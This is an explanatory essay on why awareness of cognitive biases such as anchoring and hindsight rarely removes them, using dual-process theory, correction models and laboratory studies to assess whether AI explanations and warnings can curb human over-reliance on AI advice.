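# Why knowing about cognitive biases rarely removes them, and what this means for using explanations to curb over-trust in AI

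## Cognitive biases, over-trust in AI and how each is measured

A cognitive bias is an error in judgment that leans in a predictable direction, relative to a stated standard of correctness. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s, and people who learn about one usually go on showing it. Researchers studying artificial intelligence have similarly found that people who see an AI system's reasons for an answer often accept the answer even when it is wrong, although one purpose of showing reasons is to let people catch mistakes. If the two problems have the same cause, remedies that work for one should work for the other. Otherwise, the comparison could mislead designers of AI systems.

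### Heuristics, biases and the G.I. Joe fallacy

A heuristic is a fast rule of judgment that uses little information and is often good enough. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective" but also a source of systematic error. In one of them, adjustment from an anchor, a person estimates a number by starting from an available value and adjusting it. This leads to a bias called anchoring, in which the estimate stays too close to the starting value.

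Price tags give a simple example of a cognitive bias. The leftmost digits carry most of the information in a price, so a shopper who starts from the 19 in $19.99 will usually be about right. But $19.99 feels like a noticeably better deal than $20.00, even though it is only one cent cheaper. This error is a bias because shoppers consistently underestimate the price, whereas careless guesses would be too high as often as too low.

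In a short essay, *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Santos and Gendler (2014) gave the name "G.I. Joe fallacy" to the idea that knowing is half the battle. The name comes from *G.I. Joe*, a 1980s American cartoon whose public service announcements ended with that phrase. They argued that $19.99 still feels cheaper to a shopper who knows all about price endings. In their view, knowledge has little control over behaviour compared with habit, the regulation of emotion and "situation selection", which means choosing what circumstances to be in. Dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones, offer one possible explanation.

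The essay offers a name and a hypothesis but no new data. Its examples are also largely about how things feel. A shopper may feel the pull of $19.99 and still decline to cross town for it, in which case knowing about the bias has changed the behaviour without removing the impression. The belief that needs testing is that knowing about a bias is *enough* to counter it, which is a stronger claim than the cartoon's. A warning that halves an error helps but is not enough, so a useful experiment has to compare the size of the error in people with and without the knowledge.

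Debiasing tries to reduce a bias by changing the person, through warnings, training or feedback. It works only if people recognise when the lesson applies, and training must also transfer, meaning that people can use what they learned on one task in a different task or setting. Choice architecture instead changes how a decision is presented or structured, without requiring more effort from the person. For example, a class on price endings is debiasing, while rounding a shop's prices to whole dollars is choice architecture and works even on customers who have never heard of anchoring. Some measures have features of both. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before accepting advice (such as by answering first or waiting), changes the setting but does so to demand more effort.

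### Trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found it before modern AI: people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and acted on a system's incorrect advice.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI had grown since the previous edition in January 2025. They were more cautious about its size, which appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the user accountable. They also noted that independent researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in practice.

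Over-trust means believing an AI system to be more reliable than it is, while over-reliance means following its advice when it is wrong. Much of the difficulty in reading this literature comes from confusing the two. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that trust and reliance are only loosely linked, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired clerk, for example, may follow a program that he thinks is mediocre. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

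The opposite failure is under-reliance, rejecting an AI system's advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling the two apart. A person can avoid under-reliance by following all advice, or over-reliance by ignoring all of it, without judging whether any of it is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 100 questions, with advice on each from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer. Without explanations, the person follows right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. That yields 68 right answers from following right advice (85% of 80) and 8 from rejecting wrong advice (40% of 20), for an accuracy of 76%.

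Now the AI gives an explanation with each answer. The person follows correct advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, and their accuracy rises to 80%. With these invented numbers, an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would call the explanations a success.

If the person's habits stay the same but the AI is right in only 50 cases, explanations lower accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%.

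| Per 100 cases | AI right in 80, no explanation | AI right in 80, explanation | AI right in 50, no explanation | AI right in 50, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 | 76 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 12 | 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 12 | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 92% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
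| Accuracy | 76% | 80% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

The explanations had the same effect on the person in both halves of the table, making them more likely to agree with the AI whether its advice was right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanations raise accuracy by 0.10*p* because the person rejects less good advice, and lower it by 0.20(1 − *p*) because the person catches less bad advice. Overall accuracy therefore improves only when *p* is above two thirds.

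With the better AI, the person who sees explanations also does exactly as well as someone who accepts every answer unread. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general rule that the more people follow the AI, the closer joint accuracy gets to the AI's own. A person can improve on the AI only by rejecting some of its answers. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, someone who rejects exactly those 20 could score 100%, while someone who rejects only 8 answers can reach 88% at best.

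Did the explanations also make the person worse at telling good advice from bad? On the simplest measure they did. The gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice shrank from 25 percentage points to 15. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how well people pick out a signal from noise, gives a different answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat the rate of following right advice as a hit rate *H* and the rate of following wrong advice as a false-alarm rate *F*, and calculate

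*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination. The second, *c*, measures general willingness to accept advice, with lower values meaning more willingness. In the example *d′* goes from 0.78 to 0.80, which is hardly a change, while *c* drops from −0.64 to −1.24. The gap narrowed because both rates moved towards 100%, where they have less room to differ.

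Whether the explanations weakened discrimination depends on the measure, but neither measure shows any real improvement in it. Accuracy with the better AI rose anyway, which shows how accuracy can hide over-reliance.

How much the hidden errors matter depends on how harmful each kind is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. With the better AI, the explanations removed eight mistaken rejections and added four mistaken acceptances, so they did net harm there too if accepting bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice.

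Something close to this has happened with real participants. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues use to illustrate automation bias, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure carried the label of an AI suggestion, though the researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand and planted errors among them. Some workers had only to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct value. The extra chore led people to let more wrong figures through. Yet their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the workers without the chore, and the difference disappeared in regression models that controlled for the workers' characteristics. People who object less often also object less often to figures that are correct, and the two effects roughly cancelled.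 (The first few suggestions, whether all right or all wrong, made no difference to later performance. That sits badly with a generalisation Bengio and colleagues make, that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour.)

### Where the measures disagree

Researchers have not settled how much reliance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests in use, and they give conflicting results on the worked example. One counts reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than the AI is right. The better AI is right 80% of the time, so the person who accepts 80% of its advice without explanations is not over-relying, but the person who accepts 92% with explanations is. Another test counts reliance as excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which nobody in the table does. A stricter version depends on what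 the person would have answered unaided, which the example leaves out.

If people don't answer before seeing the AI's advice, it is hard to tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed it or reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used designs with more than one step, in which people typically answer, see the advice and can then revise. Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 studies, while 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

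Recording people's first answers, before they see the AI's, can considerably change the picture of over-trust. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions, and examined the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They were more stubborn than credulous. Because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, this lowered their accuracy, and a remedy that simply made them more suspicious of the AI would have lowered it further.

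Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object more fundamentally, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know at the time. They propose looking at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person sides with the AI to how often an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would. They then divide any remaining shortfall in performance into a loss from relying too much or too little overall and a loss from relying in the wrong cases. This seems right as far as it goes. If nothing about a case suggests that the AI is wrong, and the AI is more accurate than the person on average, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. A count of over-reliance therefore shows that people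 followed wrong advice, but showing that they reasoned badly takes further evidence.

All these measures suit tasks with a definite answer to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fit chatbots poorly, because a conversation may have no single moment of decision and a long reply may be partly right.

### Warnings and explanations

In this literature, an explanation is anything presented with an AI answer as a reason for it. It can be highlighted parts of the input, a written rationale, or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer. A warning about anchoring gives people information about their own minds, while an explanation gives them information about the AI. Both rely on people using that information at the right moment to correct a judgment they would otherwise have made. If explanations fail because people don't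 do this, then better-written explanations will help about as much as better-written warnings, and the effort should go into changing how people receive the AI's advice.

Explanations may not be so similar to warnings about bias. To heed a warning, people have to believe something unflattering about themselves, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, may make this harder. Explanations don't require that admission, but they usually give reasons to accept the answer they accompany, whereas a warning gives reasons for doubt. People may therefore accept a wrong answer because they ignored the explanation, much as they might ignore a warning, or because they read it and found it persuasive.

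The explanation may also have contained nothing that would have helped. Guo and colleagues note that explanations derived from the case and the AI's answer would not change the choice of a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has both. For everyone else, such an explanation can only help by making a flaw easier to spot. To separate these possibilities, an experiment has to record whether people read the explanation and whether it contained a flaw, as well as whether they accepted the advice.

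## What theories of fast and slow thinking predict about awareness

Warnings and explanations can help only people who stop to think, and dual-process theories are the best-known attempt to explain when people do. These theories suggest that knowing about a bias will seldom be enough to remove it, though for a narrower reason than popular accounts of fast and slow thinking imply.

### A fast answer and a slow check

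Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the labels System 1, for fast, effortless thinking, and System 2, for slow, effortful thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, dropped these labels because they wrongly suggest two specific systems in the brain. They also dropped most of the contrasts usually drawn with them, since fast thinking can be right and slow thinking can be biased. They defined fast processes as autonomous, meaning that they run whenever triggered, whether or not the person wants them to. Slow processes depend on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they think, and let people consider a possibility without believing it.

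In the version of the theory that Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman share, a judgment begins with a fast process that brings an answer to mind, along with a stronger or weaker feeling that the answer is right. When the feeling is strong, people tend to give that answer without thinking further. They start to reason mainly when a question is hard or new and they care about getting it right. Even then, they must set the first answer aside and find a better one.

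Fast and slow thinking can lead to different answers to the same logic puzzle. In experiments from 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Yet 71% of participants accepted this argument, while only 10% accepted one of the same form that ended with the absurd claim that some millionaires are not rich.

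Time pressure, or a second task that fills working memory, makes people judge an argument more by whether they believe its conclusion and less by whether the conclusion follows. Evans and Stanovich take this as a sign that people did not check the logic, because if the task had only become harder, their mistakes should have been random.

People who skip the check don't seem to know they have skipped it. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, which about 10% of people make. Most pick A alone or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions those symbols. When asked why, they justify their choice by the logic of the task, and Evans and Stanovich knew of no participant who had ever given the matching symbols as the reason. Someone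 who had read about this bias would therefore have trouble recognising it in their own answer, because the answer would seem to them to rest on logic.

According to this theory, knowledge about a bias can affect an answer only once the person starts to reason, and having the knowledge does not make them start. Critics doubt that there are two kinds of process. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argued that Evans and Stanovich's model ends up looking much like the single-process theory they reject. This dispute has limited bearing on the question of awareness, because even if thinking is a single process, knowledge about a bias would not help people who stop thinking before they consider it.

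### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Kahneman compared cognitive biases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with fins that open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. Like Santos and Gendler's shopper, that person has changed their belief but still has the same impression.

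However, people who have measured the lines get the answer right, so the false impression that remains does no harm. With many cognitive biases, people still get the answer wrong even when they know about the bias.

Part of the difference is that a ruler can measure a line independently of the illusion, whereas people estimating next year's sales have no such tool. People can also know a line's true length while still seeing it as longer, but someone whom an anchor has led to an estimate of 70 believes the number is about 70 and has nothing to compare that estimate with.

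Some knowledge does weaken a bias at its source, which does not happen with the lines. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked 116 students to draw a slip from a bag and then estimate how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The students believed the draw was random, but every slip with a number on it read 1,930. Those who drew the number gave higher estimates than those who drew a blank slip. Across the studies, though, people who knew more about the subject of the question, rather than about anchoring, were less susceptible to such anchors, presumably because they could recall an answer instead of building one.

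### What it takes to override an intuition

In *Miserliness in Human Cognition* (2018), Stanovich distinguished three things a person needs to override an intuition. The person needs the knowledge to work out a better answer, which he calls mindware. They must detect that the intuition conflicts with that knowledge. And they must sustain the override, suppressing the intuition while they work out the better answer.

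*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes a gamble in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10% against 9%, yet people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. To choose well, they have to know how to compare proportions, notice that the proportions favour the small tray, and resist the appeal of the nine red marbles while they work this out.

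A failure at any step spoils the answer, so improving a step that rarely fails achieves little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people know how to compare proportions, 40% of those notice the conflict, and 70% of those sustain the override. Then about 25% reach the right answer by reasoning (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7). Teaching everyone to compare proportions would raise this to 28%, while a prompt that doubled the rate of noticing would raise it to 50%. A lesson can therefore teach people what it was meant to teach and still barely change what they do.

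A lesson on bias may not teach the most useful knowledge. A person can know that people neglect denominators and still be slow at comparing fractions. A warning shown with the trays should help more, since it prompts the person to look for a conflict at that moment. Evans and Stanovich describe a similar result, in which people of higher cognitive ability suppressed belief bias only when specifically instructed to reason logically. The instruction prompted them to reason, but they also needed the ability. On this view, training has to teach both a method and the signs that it applies. Changing the setting can make the override unnecessary, for instance by labeling each tray with the chance of winning.

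### How people know when to stop and think

The hardest part of this account to explain is how a person notices that a fast answer conflicts with a slow one. They would seem to need the slow answer already, but then they have already reasoned, and something else must have prompted them to do it. De Neys argues that the usual explanations assume what they are meant to explain. Evans and Stanovich's feeling of rightness avoids this circularity because it comes with the fast answer. However, it is an unreliable guide to whether that answer is wrong, since on some tasks people's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

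De Neys thinks it is a mistake to assume that fast thinking can't produce the correct answer to these problems. In two-response experiments, people first answer as quickly as they can, often while also holding something in memory, and then answer again with unlimited time. In one problem, people work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. People who end up at 5 cents typically gave that answer the first time too, whereas they would usually have started at 10 if they had needed reasoning to correct their first hunch.

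De Neys also cites one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) restricted people's opportunity to deliberate on a wide range of classic problems. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. Deliberation therefore helped, but most of the people who could answer correctly did so without much time to think, and more than a third of answers were wrong even when people weren't rushed.

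Even people who get these problems wrong have some sense that their answer may be wrong. They tend to take longer and feel less confident on a problem with a misleading cue than on a matched problem without one, though some studies have not found this. De Neys proposes that fast thinking often produces both the correct answer and the misleading one, and that people start to reason when the two are close enough in strength to leave them unsure.

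De Neys acknowledges that no experiment can guarantee that people did no reasoning before their first answer. In a reply, Dewey also argued for a weaker form of the disputed assumption, that fast thinking might produce both answers while only slow thinking can select the correct one. Still, the claim that people *always* need reasoning to get such problems right looks hard to defend.

If De Neys is right, a warning to take doubts seriously can help someone who faintly senses that 10 cents is wrong, but not someone who has no competing intuition to strengthen. For the same reason, extra time should help only modestly. The best training would be to practice the correct principle until it comes to mind quickly, which some trials of bias training have tried. Changing the setting would work by making the right cue more prominent or by giving feedback, because a surprising result makes people think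 again without having to notice a problem themselves.

The same reasoning applies to AI advice. A radiologist may feel that something is wrong with an AI's reading of a scan before working out what, and a pause gives that doubt time to strengthen. A layperson has no rival answer in mind, so they may gain nothing from the pause.

### How far to correct

An override replaces one answer with another, which suits a choice between two trays. But when an unwanted influence shifts an estimate, the person has to work out how much to adjust it. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), Wilson and Brekke use "mental contamination" to mean unconscious or uncontrollable processing that leads to a judgment the person does not want. They argue that people can correct it only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can control their response well enough to adjust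 it.

Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, give the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, who interviews a young African-American attorney and at once finds him arrogant. She later wonders whether his race affected her impression. Even if she wants to be fair, she cannot tell how much of her impression came from his manner and how much, if any, came from his race, because people are aware of such judgments but not of the process that produced them.

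The size of a correction matters as well as its direction. Suppose an anchor pushes an estimate up by 12. A person who thinks the push was 5 subtracts 5 and ends up 7 too high, while one who thinks it was 20 subtracts 20 and ends up 8 too low. In general, if the true push is *b* and the person subtracts *a*, the remaining error is *b* − *a*. With a push of 12, subtracting any amount between 0 and 24 reduces the error. Someone who subtracts 30 ends up 18 too low, which is worse than not correcting at all, and someone who gets the direction wrong and adds 5 ends up 17 too high.

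The two people who subtracted 5 and 20 have an average error of only −0.5. An experimenter who compared group averages would conclude that awareness had nearly removed the bias, even though one person is still off by 7 and the other by 8. Awareness can also create errors. If the anchor never affected someone, *b* is zero, and any correction is a mistake.

As this would suggest, the studies that Wilson and Brekke reviewed had mixed results. In a passage reproduced by Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, they report that awareness eliminated the unwanted influence in some studies, led people to correct too little or too much in others, and made no difference in the rest. Some priming studies found overcorrection. In these studies, researchers bring an idea such as kindness to mind and then ask people for their opinion of a stranger. People usually rate the stranger as kinder, but those who realised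 that an arbitrary event had prompted the idea often rated the stranger as *less* kind than they otherwise would have. Priming research has since replicated poorly, so this reversal is better treated as an illustration than as proof. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example of undercorrection, in which a warning that interested parties were repeating certain facts greatly reduced the effect of the repetition but did not eliminate it.

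Econlib's post adds that economists would probably count a mixture of too much and too little correction in favour of human rationality, since the errors do not all go in the same direction. That is a fair judgement of people in general, but the candidate whose interviewer corrected by 20 is still misjudged.

It is difficult for people to learn how far an anchor shifts their judgment, partly because psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman's account of it as insufficient adjustment is disputed. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* recommends discarding the current version of that account, but still looks to some kind of adjustment model to replace it. Wilson and colleagues' anchoring paper describes another theory, in which people search their memory for reasons why the anchor might be about right. If that theory is right, adjusting the final estimate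 would not supply the reasons that never came to mind.

People can also notice an influence on their choices without correcting it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) showed people a series of six red or blue squares, each labelled with the chance that its source was correct, and asked which colour was the true one. The researchers carefully explained that a source that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip, but participants still leaned towards the colours that such sources showed. In two of the experiments, with 32 people each, participants also rated how far a given source had influenced their choice, and they could report that the useless sources had swayed them. They gave the rating after choosing, so they may have noticed the influence only in hindsight, too late to change that choice. But the bias persisted even though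 they made many such choices and ratings.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further, effortful step. An older view, which Wilson and Brekke trace to Descartes in a passage quoted in *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*, is that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, a reader who is tired or in a hurry after reading an AI's explanation will still believe it, even if warned beforehand.

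The correction model therefore implies that general warnings are unlikely to work. A warning such as "This system can make mistakes" gives users a reason to be suspicious but no way to judge how suspicious to be of a particular answer, so some will discount too little and others too much. Training could teach people how much to correct if it repeatedly showed them how far off they were, as long as the bias stayed about the same size from case to case. The surest remedy is to prevent the influence, for example by having people write down an estimate before they see the anchor, so that they don't have to correct for its effect.

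### Shortcuts as a sensible use of effort

The theories so far have treated a bias as something a person would remove if they could. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths ask which way of thinking gives the best result after accounting for the time and effort it takes. They find that an efficient thinker with limited resources would show some familiar biases.

Anchoring is the standard example. Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is 40 too high, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. Suppose also that a round is worth the effort only if it removes more than 4 units of error. The first three rounds remove 20, 10 and 5 units, so they are worth the effort. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person stops with an estimate that is 5 too high. Everyone who thinks this way errs toward the anchor, though by this standard none of them has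 thought too little. If the estimate mattered twice as much, a fourth round would be worth the effort, and the error would shrink to 2.5.

Telling such a person that estimates tend to stay too close to an anchor has no effect unless it persuades them that the error is larger than they thought or that accuracy matters more. Raising the stakes should work better than explaining the bias. Training should help if it makes each round of thought quicker, and a change of setting should help if it provides a better starting point or an easier way to check. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to people deciding whether to check an AI's answer.

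A theory like this can explain too much. If researchers can freely choose how heavily it penalizes effort, almost any error looks rational, so the theory is testable only when they measure that penalty separately, or vary it and predict how the errors will change. The model of anchoring also explains why people stop adjusting better than it explains why they start where they do. An efficient mind would have no reason to start its estimate of the number of United Nations members from a number on a slip of paper drawn from a bag. And since the model relies on adjustment, evidence against adjustment also counts against the model.

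### Errors in the question or the standard

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that many supposed biases come from how researchers word their questions or from the standard they use to judge the answers. The best-known example he disputes is the Linda problem. Participants read a sketch of a woman who fits the stereotype of a feminist, then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But in ordinary speech "likely" can mean something closer to "plausible given what you have told me", and people who read it that way have given a sensible answer to a different question. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error becomes much rarer.

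Gigerenzer also objects to dual-process theories as explanations. Evans and Stanovich quote him as saying that such theories exemplify "the backwards development from precise theories to surrogates". They reply that on almost every classic task, some participants give the standard answer, and these participants tend to score higher on intelligence tests. This advantage largely disappears when the task has realistic, familiar content. Evans and Stanovich conclude that both sides have a point, because the common response often suits ordinary life but is wrong for the problem at hand. Their argument has some force, since it would be odd for more able people to converge on a mistaken standard, but these people may just be better at guessing which answer a psychologist wants.

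Both camps can agree that how well a shortcut works depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it contains useful cues that people have had practice with, and hostile when it lacks such cues or when someone arranges them for their own advantage, as advertisers do with a price of $19.99. For detailed, fluent reasons, the environment may be changing from benign to hostile. Among people, such reasons have long been a fair sign that the speaker understands the question, but a language model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

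If Gigerenzer is right, warning people about their biases may harm them by teaching them to distrust shortcuts that serve them well. On his view, training should focus on putting problems into a form people can handle and on recognising where a shortcut works. Rewriting the question should help most. Guo and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance is similar to his complaint about standards.

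### How deeply rooted are biases?

Writers on bias often say that it persists because it is deeply rooted. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found too little evidence that training improves people's decisions in real life, and described this as consistent with theories that bias has a "hard-wired" neural and evolutionary origin. The finding is equally consistent with bias being a habit that people have practised for decades. The same review reports that most of the training games it covered still had an effect at least two weeks later, which would be unexpected if bias were hard-wired.

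An automatic bias is not necessarily innate, and the two claims need different evidence. A bias is automatic if it arises without intention and is hard to stop. There is good evidence that anchoring, at least, is automatic, since Wilson and colleagues found that people had difficulty avoiding it even when warned in advance. A bias is innate if it develops without the relevant experience. Showing that would take evidence from young children, very different cultures or related species. Finding a similar pattern among educated adults is not enough, because they have also had similar schooling.

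Automatic responses can be learned. Evans and Stanovich classify both inborn mechanisms and rules that people have practised until they no longer need attention as fast processes. For example, an adult who sees 2 + 2 thinks of 4 without trying, but had to learn the answer. The tendency to judge $19.99 as much cheaper than $20 must also be at least partly learned, since it depends on reading numerals from left to right. A learned response may be just as hard to suppress at a given moment as an innate one, but further learning may replace it. Evidence that a bias is automatic doesn't show how long that would take.

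Automation bias can't be an innate response to automation specifically, because automated advice is too recent. People may be applying an older tendency to go along with a source that is usually right, or they may learn from a few hundred good answers that checking is a waste of time. If the system is nearly always right, they keep learning that lesson, even with a warning under the text box.

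## Laboratory tests of warnings and self-knowledge

The most direct way to test whether awareness removes a bias is to tell some people about it, leave others uninformed, and compare their errors. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s. Most of the warnings they tried failed. A few instructions worked, but they do not seem to have worked by teaching people more about the bias.

### Warnings about hindsight

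People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976, published as a journal article in 1977), Fischhoff showed that this also happens with ordinary facts. Participants saw quiz questions with the correct answer circled and said what probability they would have given that answer if they hadn't known it. One question asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who hadn't seen the answer gave the correct one, Chinese, an average probability of 13%, while people who had seen it thought they would have given it 32%.

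In a later experiment, 109 paid volunteers did this for 27 questions. Fischhoff urged one group to work as hard as possible and warned another about the bias. The warning gave the direction of the error, worked through an example with numbers, and explained that people find it hard to imagine believing an answer they know to be wrong. It also advised the volunteers to think about how the wrong answer might have fitted with what they knew, and not to overcorrect.

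| Group | Mean probability given to correct answers | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the answers | 52.6% | – |
| Saw the answers, no further instruction | 62.2% | 9.6 |
| Saw the answers, urged to work hard | 61.8% | 9.2 |
| Saw the answers, told about the bias | 63.1% | 10.5 |

The warning made no visible difference. Volunteers joined whichever group's session suited them, and the people who did not see the answers came from an earlier experiment. These weaknesses in the design could have hidden a useful effect, but only if the warned group happened to be unusually prone to the bias.

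Fischhoff pointed out that a failed warning is hard to interpret. The researcher may have misunderstood the bias or explained it badly, or people may have understood the explanation and been unable to use it. He favoured the last possibility, arguing that people immediately connect a new fact with everything else they know about the subject and can't easily undo those connections.

The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a similar failure in a legal setting. Participants decided whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood, using the rule that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding was above 10%. Of those who did not know whether a flood had occurred, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary, but 57% of those who knew that one had occurred found the city negligent. When participants who knew about the flood were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56%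 still found the city negligent.

However, Fischhoff described a case in which explaining a bias worked. In experiments by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. They went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers revealed that the scores were invented. A fuller debriefing, which discussed why first impressions persist and how to weaken them, largely eliminated the false belief. These participants had to give up a belief based on a worthless score, which is easier than imagining not knowing something true, as Fischhoff's participants had to do.

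### Warnings about anchors

An arbitrary number should also be easier to disregard than a correct answer. To test this, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students, who all said they knew little about the subject, to estimate how many physicians the local Yellow Pages listed. Students who saw no anchor estimated 219 on average. The others copied down an ID number and judged whether the number of physicians was higher or lower than the ID number.

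Most of the students with an ID number also received one of seven warnings. The vaguest said only that a number in a person's head can influence later answers. More specific ones explained that large numbers push estimates up, or identified the ID number as a possible influence. One was deliberately wrong and said that large numbers make people guess too low. Some students read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others only after they had given an estimate, which they could then revise.

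Every group that saw the ID number, whatever warning it received, gave significantly higher estimates than the group that did not see it. The students did try to correct their estimates. Three groups that learned the right direction before comparing the numbers gave average estimates between 487 and 539, while the group that learned the wrong direction averaged 641. Students who read the warning after answering lowered their estimates from an average of 745, but not enough. They seem to have known which way to adjust but not how far, as Wilson and Brekke's correction model predicts.

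The experiment is better evidence that warnings don't eliminate anchoring than that they have no effect. Each group had only about 45 students, and the estimates were so skewed that the researchers analysed their logarithms. A warning could have removed a fair part of the bias without producing a statistically significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

In another experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students a chance to win dinner for two. For half of them, the prize went to the best estimate of the number of physicians, and for the rest it depended on a question about varieties of rice. The anchor raised estimates of the number of physicians in both groups, and there was no sign that the incentive to be accurate reduced its effect.

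People may correct too little for anchors because they doubt that an irrelevant number could affect them. But in priming studies such as Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), people overcorrected once the researchers reminded them of the priming task. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people correct according to their own theories of what influences them. If so, the same warning could cause too little correction for one influence and too much for another.

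Warnings about anchors once seemed to work in one important case, when people generated the anchors themselves. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) distinguished these anchors from ones an experimenter provides. For example, someone estimating vodka's freezing point might start from the freezing point of water and work down. They adjust deliberately, so a warning to adjust further should help. An anchor from an experimenter instead brings to mind facts that make it seem about right, and a warning does not remove those facts. As predicted, both warnings and payment for accuracy affected answers that began from self-generated anchors, but not answers that began from provided ones.

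Larger tests did not confirm that exception. The original test of warnings had only 48 participants, recruited at a train station near Boston. Smith and Norris (2019, *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*) repeated it with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their warning described an estate agent who thinks first of the last house she assessed and so misjudges the value of the next one. With self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another, and reduced adjustment in the third. It had no effect with provided anchors.

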